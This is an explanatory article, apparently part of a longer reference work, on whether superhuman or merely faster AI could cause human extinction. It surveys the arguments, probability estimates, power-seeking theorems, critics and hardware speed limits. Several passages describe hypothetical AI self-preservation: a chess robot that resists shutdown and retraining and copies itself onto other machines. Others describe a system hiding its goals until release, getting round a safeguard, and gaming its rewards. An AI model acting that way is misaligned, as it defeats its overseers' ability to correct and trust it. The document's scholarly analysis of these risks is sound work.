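# Does AI That Is Smarter Than Humans, or Merely Faster, Pose a Risk of Human Extinction?

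## What exactly is claimed, and who first claimed it?

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems will cause the death of every human. Mathematicians and computer scientists have warned since the early 1950s that machines smarter than their makers might take control from them, and by the 1990s the warnings included extinction. For decades the discussion took place mostly outside universities. Since 2023, many of the field's best-known scientists and the heads of several companies that build the most capable systems have publicly backed the concern.

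The strong claim is that building an AI system smarter than its makers threatens the survival of the human species. A second claim, about speed, starts from the idea that a system only as clever as a competent person would be superhuman in effect if it ran at electronic speed. At ten thousand times the pace of a human brain, for instance, it would do more than a year's thinking every hour.

People who accept the strong claim disagree about how likely extinction is. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, goes furthest. It argues that extinction is the outcome to expect if researchers build superintelligent AI by anything like present methods. Many others hold only that the chance is high enough to deserve the attention of governments. A critic could refute MIRI's position by showing that people would probably survive, but would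 have to show that the danger is negligible to refute the milder one.

### Terms

Human-level AI is a system that can do the intellectual work of a competent person in nearly all fields. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it can do nothing else. MIRI expects weaker AI systems to have an uneven mix of skills, some below the human range and some far above it, so engineers may never build a machine that matches a person evenly in every field.

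Superintelligence is a system that far outperforms the best human minds in nearly all fields. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields, so a machine that excelled at physics but couldn't persuade anyone would not qualify. *The Singularity*, by David Chalmers (2010), suggests a gap at least as wide as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse. "Smarter than its makers" could describe a machine that far ahead or one only slightly better than its own engineers, and an argument that works for the first may fail for the second.

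Neither definition requires a conscious machine. Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. Chalmers measured intelligence only by behaviour, arguing that a system whose output seemed superintelligent would transform the world whether or not it had inner experience.

Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the machine in the speed claim a "speed superintelligence", meaning a system that does what a human mind does, but faster by several factors of ten. Quality of thought is how well a system reasons, apart from how fast it runs or how many copies of it run. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, compares this to baking, where a baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. It also gives the example of searching for a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a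 tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Neither arrangement helps much if the searchers lack the quality of thought to tell a good answer from a bad one.

Chalmers assumed that speeding up a system without any other relevant change does not make it more intelligent. If he is right, the speed claim is not a special case of the strong claim and needs its own evidence.

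Misalignment is a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and those its makers intended. Suppose engineers want a system that gives honest advice, but they reward it whenever users approve of its advice, and it learns to flatter users instead. That system is misaligned, even though it has no malice, is not malfunctioning in the ordinary sense, and may be extremely good at flattery.

Extinction means that every human dies. A pandemic that killed half the world's population would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild. If humans permanently lost control, they might live on, even comfortably, but they could no longer change the world's course. Writers on AI risk often fail to distinguish between these outcomes, and evidence that AI might cause one is not necessarily evidence that it would cause another.

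### The argument in five premises

With these terms in hand, the case for the strong claim comes down to five premises.

1. People can build an AI system smarter than they are.
2. Such a system would have goals of its own, in the sense that it would steer events towards some outcomes and away from others.
3. Those goals would differ from the ones its makers intended.
4. The system could prevail over people who tried to stop it.
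5. Its prevailing would kill everyone.

If all five hold, building the system leads to extinction. With "might" in place of "would", the conclusion is that building it risks extinction, and most of the argument's defenders claim no more than that.

The conclusion depends on all five premises, so moderate doubts add up quickly. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 80 percent, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion only about 33 percent (0.8 to the fifth power). At 95 percent for each premise, the result is 77 percent. These numbers are illustrative and cover only one route to extinction. Another route, in which a person deliberately uses an obedient AI system to kill on a vast scale, does not depend on premise 2 or premise 3.

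MIRI presents its case in much the same order, but combines the last two premises under the heading that building superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. They are better kept separate, since a system might win every contest with humanity and still leave people alive, because it had some use for them or because killing them was not worth the effort.

Premise 1 drew much of the early philosophical opposition. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computation can reproduce human thought, because the brain relies on quantum processes that follow no algorithm. Chalmers replies that even if the brain does exploit unusual physics, it is still a physical mechanism, and engineers could in principle build another that exploits the same physics. The philosopher John Searle argued that a machine could copy human behaviour perfectly and still understand nothing. Chalmers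 replies that a machine that behaves in every respect like a superintelligence is as dangerous as one that understands what it is doing. These replies seem to answer the objections, but they establish only that human-level AI is possible. Getting from there to something much smarter needs a separate argument.

Speed matters mainly to premise 4. Running a machine faster does not change its goals, but a system that could revise a plan in seconds would have an advantage over opponents who needed days to hold a meeting. The speed version of the argument replaces premise 1 with the claim that people can build a system that matches a competent person and runs far faster, and it keeps the other four premises. Premise 1 then becomes easier to accept and premise 4 harder, because the machine's advantage must come from speed alone rather than from superior reasoning. Speed could also lead indirectly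 to the strong claim, because fast machine researchers might soon design a smarter machine.

### History of the idea

Alan Turing (1951), one of the founders of computer science, made an early version of the claim in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He thought that once machines began to think, they would soon surpass human powers. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes Turing's conclusion, which predicts a loss of human control but not extinction: "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

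The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, added a mechanism, the "intelligence explosion", in which machines that surpass people at everything also surpass them at designing machines. Good was hopeful about it. The essay opens by asserting that human survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine, which is close to the reverse of the modern warning. In a passage reproduced on the website organism.earth, Good also made the earliest of these comparisons between electronic and biological speed. He thought computers would probably gain an advantage of "say a million over the brain" in pulse rate, but he doubted that speed would be enough, because an ultraintelligent machine would probably also have to do a vast number of things in parallel.

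In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out a timetable and calculated that computing would get cheaper ever faster once machines began working as computer scientists. He worried about "future shock", meaning a century's worth of inventions arriving in about a year, but made no claim about extinction.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, first made the extinction claim in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He told a NASA symposium that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. I. J. Good's earlier, hopeful forecast about such a machine had depended on its being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and Vinge complained that Good had not followed up the disturbing consequences. Vinge listed the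 physical extinction of the human race as one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening. The paper also makes the claim about AI that is merely faster than humans, under the name "weak superhumanity".

Vinge did not explain in detail why a superhuman machine would kill people. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued that a machine indifferent to people might have another use for the atoms in their bodies. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) then gave the argument a book-length academic treatment. It distinguished superintelligence based on speed, on quality, and on the pooling of many lesser minds, and argued that catastrophe is the likely result unless people take great care to prevent it.

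The broadest endorsement came on 30 May 2023, in a one-sentence statement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories agreed that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The statement gave the claim more standing, but it contains no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, so a signatory need not accept MIRI's forecast or even think extinction likely.

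Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, brought the most uncompromising version of the claim to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that sufficiently smart systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones, and that humanity would lose the conflict.

Some of the predictions in this literature have the wrong dates. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. A missed date does not refute any of the five premises, because none of them includes a date. But it is a reason to distrust confident timetables, including sceptical ones such as Chalmers's 2010 statement that human-level AI within three decades would be a surprise.

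### AI systems in December 2026

When Yudkowsky and Soares's book appeared, AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) already cited systems that drafted legal briefs, solved advanced mathematics problems and diagnosed illness at expert level. Fifteen months later, the strongest systems work as agents, carrying out long computer tasks with little or no supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also do original mathematics. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how waves focus that had been open since 1991. More than a billion people use AI, and it writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, one of the 2023 signatories,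 expects a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two or three years, as The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* (October 2026).

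## Why would a system smarter than its makers be dangerous to them?

Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on human decisions about forests, farmland and hunting. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019), and asks whether people could stay in control of their own future alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. People put gorillas in this position without needing to hate them, because they wanted timber and the land where gorillas lived.

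Joseph Carlsmith discusses the same comparison with chimpanzees in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. A single human without education or tools would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many habitats, so culture and technology may explain human dominance as much as raw intelligence does. More importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas engineers control many aspects of the systems they build. The comparison shows that the less intelligent side can end up in the other's power. Whether that would happen to people depends on what the machine tried to do, and the core argument is an attempt to predict this without knowing the machine's design.

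### The argument step by step

The argument begins with the claim that capable systems will have goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave a theoretical reason for this in a 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. A system that could inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such inconsistencies, and an agent without them behaves as if it were maximising a single score, which economists call expected utility. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thinks this pressure is weaker than it sounds, because an agent that rarely meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them.

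Commercial pressure is a simpler reason. Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that make and carry out plans because so much valuable work requires planning. He gave a 20 percent chance that this was wrong, partly because collections of specialised tools might do the same work without any of them planning in a worrying way. That doubt was reasonable in 2021 but is much weaker now that companies sell AI agents.

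A system's goals are a problem only if they are the wrong ones. Engineers adjust a modern system's network until its behaviour scores well on some measure, rather than writing its goals line by line, so they get whatever goals happened to produce the score. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is sceptical of the overall argument but collects examples of this going wrong. In one, the designers chose the wrong reward. They rewarded an agent for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, the reward was sound, but an agent that learned to open chests with keys also picked up the goal of collecting keys. Where there were plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. These systems were simple and their faults were easy to see, but a more capable system that understood its situation would have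 a reason to hide any goal its makers would want to remove.

Bostrom argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine need not notice that its goal is foolish and adopt a better one. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could have almost any final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A machine could be superhumanly skilled in this sense and use that skill to count the grains of sand on a beach. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent makes it better at losing, and learning what people mean by "good" gives it no reason to start winning.

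Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis, since a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He also presents it as a claim about what is possible, not what is likely. Carlsmith, crediting Chalmers, acknowledges that intelligence and decent goals might still tend to occur together in the systems people actually build. The thesis therefore removes the guarantee that a superintelligence would be wise and kind, but it doesn't establish how likely one is to be otherwise.

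According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, some things are useful for almost any final goal, so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology, and more resources. Omohundro had already described similar tendencies in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He called them drives and expected them in advanced systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted".

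Omohundro's standard example is a robot built to play chess. Suppose its only goal is to win as many games as possible, it wins 100 a day, and its owners plan to switch it off permanently tonight. If it lets them, it will win no more games. Suppose it could instead copy itself onto another company's computers, with a 10 percent chance of running there undisturbed for a year. That plan would yield 3,650 wins on average (0.1 × 365 × 100), so the robot would choose it over doing nothing. The figures are invented, but any chance above zero would give the same result, because the robot has no future wins to lose by trying. Two copies would win twice as many games as one, so it also has a reason to take over more machines. It would resist being retrained to play draughts for the same reason it would resist being switched off, since it would then win no more chess games. Its owners matter to this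 calculation only if they help or hinder its winning. The result would change if the robot's goal also gave enough weight to what its owners wanted.

A modest goal does not automatically avoid the problem. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again and again, because each count would make it very slightly more certain that it had succeeded. It would stop only if counting had a drawback or if it had something better to do.

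Greater intelligence also makes a system harder to correct. Omohundro argued that a machine good at finding means to its ends will treat a safeguard as an obstacle. If its makers forbid it to rewrite its own code, it could build a separate program to do the rewriting. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread and is not smarter than the people containing it.

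Good behaviour also offers little reassurance. Bostrom describes a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It would cooperate with people while this produced more digits, and destroy them once it expected that to produce more. Until then, a misaligned system that was waiting would look the same as a well-aligned one. Carlsmith thinks such deception is possible but requires fairly specific conditions. The system must care about what happens after testing, gain enough from release to make the pretence worthwhile, and fool people who are watching for deception. He expects ordinary testing to expose many of the failures in less cunning systems.

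### How likely is the bad outcome?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that every step of this argument is close to certain under present methods. They argue that engineers grow AI systems rather than design them, and that training does not reliably produce the goals it rewards. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food but produced a species that invented calorie-free sweeteners. They think very few of the strange goals a superintelligence might acquire this way would be best served by a world with people in it. If people lost the resulting conflict, they could not learn from the mistake and try again. MIRI calls it "very likely" that a superintelligence would pursue goals and "very likely" that they would be the wrong ones, but argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert extinction.

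Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. His conclusion is about an "existential catastrophe" by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the potential value of humanity's future.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build and afford AI systems that plan, understand power, and beat the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
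| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

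He rounded the result to 5 percent. In May 2022 he revised it to more than 10 percent.

A revision of that size does not require a dramatic change of mind. If premise 1 were certain, the result would be 7.9 percent. If premise 2 were certain too, which is plausible now that companies sell agents, it would be 9.9 percent. Premise 3, which covers the hardest technical question, affects the result more. With the other figures at their original values, raising it from 40 to 80 percent doubles the result to 10.3 percent, and cutting it to 10 percent reduces the result to 1.3 percent. The result would pass 50 percent only if the six premises averaged at least about 89 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept figures that high, so they disagree with Carlsmith more about the inputs than about the structure of the argument.

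They also disagree about whether multiplication is a fair method. People hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the result. Carlsmith accepts that this is a danger, and he checked his figure with a three-premise version (65, 35 and 20 percent). It also gave about 5 percent, although he admits that the first version may have influenced the second. Catastrophe could also happen if one of his premises were false, so he treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. His most pessimistic values gave about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he chose his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 percent, which he later raised to 4. That is some evidence that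 Carlsmith's figure is not a personal quirk, but both men used the same six premises.

Neither figure is an estimate of extinction, because premise 5 is about people losing power. The chance that people lose power and all die must be below Carlsmith's 5 percent unless losing power always leads to everyone's death, which his argument does not claim.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Carlsmith's premises 3 and 4 depend on instrumental convergence, which Omohundro and Bostrom supported with examples rather than proofs. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects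 as much reward as possible. They kept the environment fixed and asked which actions were optimal for most possible reward functions.

In a simple example, an agent at a fork can go left to state A, where it must stay forever, or go right and choose between staying in B and staying in C. Any three different rewards can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways, and A gets the highest reward in only two of them. Going right is therefore optimal in the other four. If A represents being switched off, the agent earns more reward by avoiding it under most of these assignments.

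"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as an agent's average ability to achieve goals across many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets whatever reward is there, while a state where it can choose the better of two final outcomes has a power of 2/3. The paper shows that a choice is optimal for most reward functions if its possible long-run outcomes include a copy of those available from another choice, plus some extra ones. In Pac-Man, a ghost can end the game, but staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes available. Survival is therefore optimal under most reward functions for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's real scoring system.

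The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments, and Turner and colleagues point out that policies learned in complicated environments are rarely optimal. They made no prediction about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale. They also define "most" by counting every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers try to choose good ones. And they define power as having many options open, which an agent can have without taking any power from people. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli showed that similar tendencies appear in many decision procedures that are not optimal, provided that changing some parameter can redirect the procedure towards different outcomes.

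A larger problem is that conclusions about reward functions may not apply to trained systems. Training uses rewards to adjust a network, but the finished network may not pursue reward at all. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Turner himself has made this point, and says it is an open empirical question whether today's most advanced systems represent being shut down as undesirable.

Thorstad's criticism would apply even without that gap. He separates three claims that writers often conflate: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue power, and that many will pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Only the third supports a forecast of catastrophe, and in his view neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish it. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would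 not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Almost any AI system will be misaligned to some degree, even if it only slightly overvalues green tea. The argument requires systems so badly misaligned that they would accept the disempowerment of humanity to achieve their goals.

Thorstad doubts that training will produce systems that carry out instructions in harmful ways their makers did not intend, because language models understand instructions far better than the simple agents in the usual examples. Russell had imagined a machine told to cure cancer quickly that gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that the model could recognise what the instruction was intended to mean. It is weaker evidence about what an agent would do during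 a long task with real incentives to cut corners, and under the orthogonality thesis a system could understand morality perfectly without acting on it. Still, Thorstad is right that the old examples of machines that follow crude, literal readings of their instructions do not automatically apply to systems trained on most of what people have written.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow concedes more to the pessimists but still finds their conclusion weakly supported. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out what it would probably choose. He finds that Sia favours choices that leave less to chance, that preserve its present desires, and that lead to more choices later, but he finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. Whether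 an agent should pursue something depends on the drawbacks of pursuing it as well as the benefit of having it. If Sia's only goal were to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources would delay the delivery.

Gallow's method has a weakness too, because it treats the value that Sia places on one possible world as independent of the value it places on any other. Real goals tend to follow patterns. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips, for example, will probably like a world with a million and one. Such goals may give an agent more reason to gather resources than random ones do. Even the finding about preserving desires is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that a rational agent has no general reason to protect its goals, because once it has dropped a goal, it no longer wants the thing it has stopped pursuing.

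The milk example also suggests that gathering resources is a bad idea for an agent that finds it slow, expensive or risky, so the critics' case seems weakest for an agent powerful enough to avoid those problems. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may predict little, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. It adds that the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A superintelligence might well have that chance, but today's systems do not, so any restraint they show would be limited evidence of how a far more powerful system would behave.

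### The objection that intelligence brings no wish to dominate

Some prominent scientists think this argument projects human psychology onto machines. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that animals have a survival instinct and an urge to dominate because they evolved in competition with one another. AI systems didn't evolve that way, they argued, so they have no reason to acquire those instincts. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, which is different from wanting something. He thinks the two seem inseparable only because evolution put them together in humans.

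Pinker's distinction between intelligence and goals is close to the orthogonality thesis. He concludes from it that a superintelligence need not want to rule, while Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence need not care about people. Both conclusions follow, so we can't tell from the distinction alone how dangerous a superintelligence would be.

The standard reply to LeCun is that an AI could be dangerous without any urge to dominate. The chess robot has no survival instinct, but it cannot win games while switched off, so its goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, condenses the argument to roughly this point. Turner and colleagues give it some mathematical support. In their theorems, most reward functions favour keeping options open, even though the agents have no psychology.

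This answers the objection that the argument projects human instincts onto machines, but it does not show that the resulting motive would be strong. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers who take the risk seriously, compare AI systems to nation-states. A state may seek power without destroying all its rivals, partly because it may care a little about the people who live in them. An AI system might similarly want some power, but not enough to destroy humanity for it. How reassuring this is depends on how easily the system could get its way, because a slight concern for people might outweigh a small net gain but not a very large one.

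### Is the danger inherent in intelligence?

Very little of the argument supports the claim that great intelligence is "inherently dangerous", if that means it leads to catastrophe however engineers build the system. Of the five premises set out earlier, only premise 4, that the system could prevail over people who tried to stop it, follows mainly from intelligence, because a superintelligence by definition outperforms people at strategy and persuasion. But a system's effects also depend on what its operators permit it to do and on the safeguards around it, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*

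Premise 2, that the system would have goals, depends on developers choosing to build agents instead of tools that only answer questions, which they have largely done for commercial reasons. Premise 3, that the goals would be the wrong ones, depends on the training method. Orthogonality makes bad goals possible, and the tomato and key examples show how training can produce them. Bostrom accepts that a deliberate effort might create a superintelligence that values human welfare, but he thinks it would probably be technically easier to create one that values only the digits of pi. Premise 5, that the system's victory would kill everyone, depends on what it wants and what it could gain from people's deaths.

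Greater intelligence makes a system more dangerous if the system has far-reaching goals that give little weight to people. A more intelligent system is more likely to recognize that power would help it achieve those goals, and it is better at gaining power. Without such goals, extra intelligence does not create a motive to harm anyone.

The outcome therefore depends on the quality of the engineering and the time available for it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that competition between the United States and China could reduce both, because each side would be tempted to cut back on safety work to finish first.

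## How much faster than a human brain can a machine think?

Most estimates start by comparing neurons with transistors. A neuron, the brain's signalling cell, fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a transistor, the switch in a computer chip, can turn on and off billions of times a second. Yudkowsky and Soares use this comparison to argue that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. Nobody has yet built a machine that thinks that fast with anything like human quality. The fastest leading language models of 2026 write a few hundred times faster than people speak, but their speed advantage on whole tasks is usually smaller and harder to measure.

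### Neurons and transistors

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a fast neuron, which fires 100 times a second, with a transistor that switches a billion times a second. The transistor is ten million times as fast. But one firing of a neuron may do more work than one switch of a transistor, so they assume that a machine needs 1,000 transistor operations in sequence to match each firing. The machine would then think 10,000 times as fast as a human brain.

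The factor of 1,000 covers only steps that happen one after another. A circuit might need far more than 1,000 transistors to imitate a neuron, but transistors that switch at the same time make a machine bigger and more expensive without making it slower. The factor is also fairly generous, because a processor can multiply two numbers in about ten ticks of its clock, and so can do about a hundred multiplications in a row in 1,000 ticks.

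The calculation covers the signal a spike carries, but not the processing that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that scientists disagree about how many transistors it would take to reproduce that processing, though they would be surprised if it needed well over 1,000 further steps in series. They also leave out the time needed to move information around a machine, the main source of delay in today's AI hardware, and assume that someone has already worked out what the brain computes and built a circuit to do it. These simplifications are reasonable in an argument about what physics permits, but they make the figure of 10,000 a poor forecast for any particular AI system.

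### Erdil's objection

Ege Erdil argues in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) that this kind of comparison is misleading. Most AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A GPU's clock ticks about a billion times a second, but no useful AI work finishes in one tick. On Nvidia's A100 GPU, fetching a number from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350.

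Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. An A100 chip needs at least about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second) for any matrix multiplication, and about 100 microseconds for one big enough to make good use of the chip. A typical large model has about 100 layers, and each layer needs at least two multiplications, one after the other. Doing 200 multiplications in series takes 20 milliseconds (200 × 100 microseconds) and produces one token, a unit of text that is usually a word or part of a word. At that rate, the model writes 50 tokens a second.

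Erdil equates this with about 20 words a second, against perhaps one word a second for a person typing quickly. Computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do, so a machine's speed advantage can be far smaller in writing than in simple operations. He also notes that a machine can match human quality and still be slower. In 1997, chess programs on home computers could play as well as the best humans only if they had far more time.

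Erdil is right that the ratio between clock speeds does not give the ratio between thinking speeds. But his limit of 50 tokens a second is partly economic, because it assumes that the operator wants to keep the chip busy. At 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds. That would allow about 1,100 tokens a second if the data could reach the processor in time, although most of the chip's capacity would go unused. Erdil also asks how fast existing models run on existing chips, while Yudkowsky and Soares ask how fast a purpose-built machine could run.

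### Serial speed and throughput

Serial speed is how quickly a system completes steps that must happen one after another. For a language model, this is the number of tokens per second in a single answer, because each token depends on all the earlier ones. Throughput is the total work a system completes per second, including work done in parallel. Erdil thinks throughput is the better basis for comparing AI systems with people, but the speed claim depends on serial speed because it is about a single mind having more time to think.

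In *How fast can an LLM go?*, Finn calculates the speed for each user and the total speed of a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. To produce one token for each of 64 simultaneous users, two of Nvidia's H100 chips must read all the parameters from memory, about 69 gigabytes, plus about 16 gigabytes of stored conversation. Together the chips can read 6.7 terabytes a second, so this takes 12.75 milliseconds. Each user gets about 78 tokens a second, and the system produces about 5,000 in total.

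If 63 of those users left, the remaining user's speed would rise only to about 96 tokens a second, because the chips would still have to read every parameter for each token. Total throughput would fall from 5,000 tokens a second to about 96. The calculation leaves out clock rate because the processors spend most of their time waiting for data. Finn's numbers are theoretical best cases, and most of the real systems he compared with such limits reached between 20 and 50 percent of them.

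Using more chips helps at first, because each one has fewer parameters to read. But the chips must combine their results several times in every layer, and this takes longer as their number grows. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) shows that speed therefore peaks at some number of chips, even for an operator with unlimited money. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, stored at 16 bits per parameter, the simplest version of his formula gives a top speed of about 236 tokens a second on 26 H100s. With 100 chips, the speed drops to about 160. Adding layers lowers the top speed, because the model must complete them in order.

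### What the fastest systems can do

Engineers have got past these limits mainly by moving memory closer to the processor. The American company Cerebras makes a single chip out of an entire silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many separate chips. According to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026), the latest Cerebras chip has just over half as much memory as an H100 but can read it about 6,000 times faster. Willison (2024) reported in August that Cerebras was running a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's language model, at 450 tokens a second. By 2025 the speed had reached about 1,500 tokens a second, 30 times Erdil's estimate.

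The most capable models are much larger, and until recently they ran only at ordinary speeds. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 Sol could write up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, up to 14 times its standard speed. The standard speed was therefore about 54 tokens a second, very close to Erdil's calculation two years earlier. According to Cerebras (2026), the fast version has the same parameters and numerical precision as the standard one, so it is not a weaker model. In October, OpenAI introduced a fast mode for a newer model that runs on Nvidia's GPUs. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, puts it at up to eight times the standard speed.

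VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reported that Cerebras has also run Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, at close to 1,000 tokens a second. This took about 20 racks of equipment. The speed is partly due to the model using only a small share of its parameters for each token. Cerebras also used speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks the predictions together.

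The highest speeds come from chips with a model built permanently into their circuits. Taalas, a Canadian startup, says its HC1 chip produces more than 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. The chip can run only the model wired into it, although owners can make limited adjustments, according to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026). That model has 8 billion parameters and is far less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Larger models may be possible, since The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports a simulation in which a group of such chips ran a 671-billion-parameter model at about 12,000 tokens a second. The chipmaker AMD bought Taalas in August 2026, as reported in Lilly's *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon* (2026).

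People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, and a token is about three-quarters of an English word. On that basis, GPT-5.6 Sol at its standard speed writes about 16 times faster than a person speaks. In Ultrafast mode it writes about 225 times faster, and the HC1 about 5,000 times faster. These ratios are only a rough guide to thinking speed, because people do much of their thinking without words, and a model may write thousands of tokens to reach a conclusion that a person reaches immediately.

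Speed is also expensive. In *Serving Intelligence*, a talk on hardware limits, Nvidia researcher Sankaralingam estimates that operators who accept answers 5 to 10 percent slower can get about five times as much work from the same resources. The investment firm Activant Capital reports that Anthropic charged six times the standard price for a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that was at first 2.5 times faster. Stratechery argues that speed will matter less as agents do more work without anyone waiting for an answer, and that companies will prefer slower, cheaper memory. If so, most AI systems will run well below the fastest speed available, though someone who wanted a fast one could still pay for it.

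### How much faster could they get?

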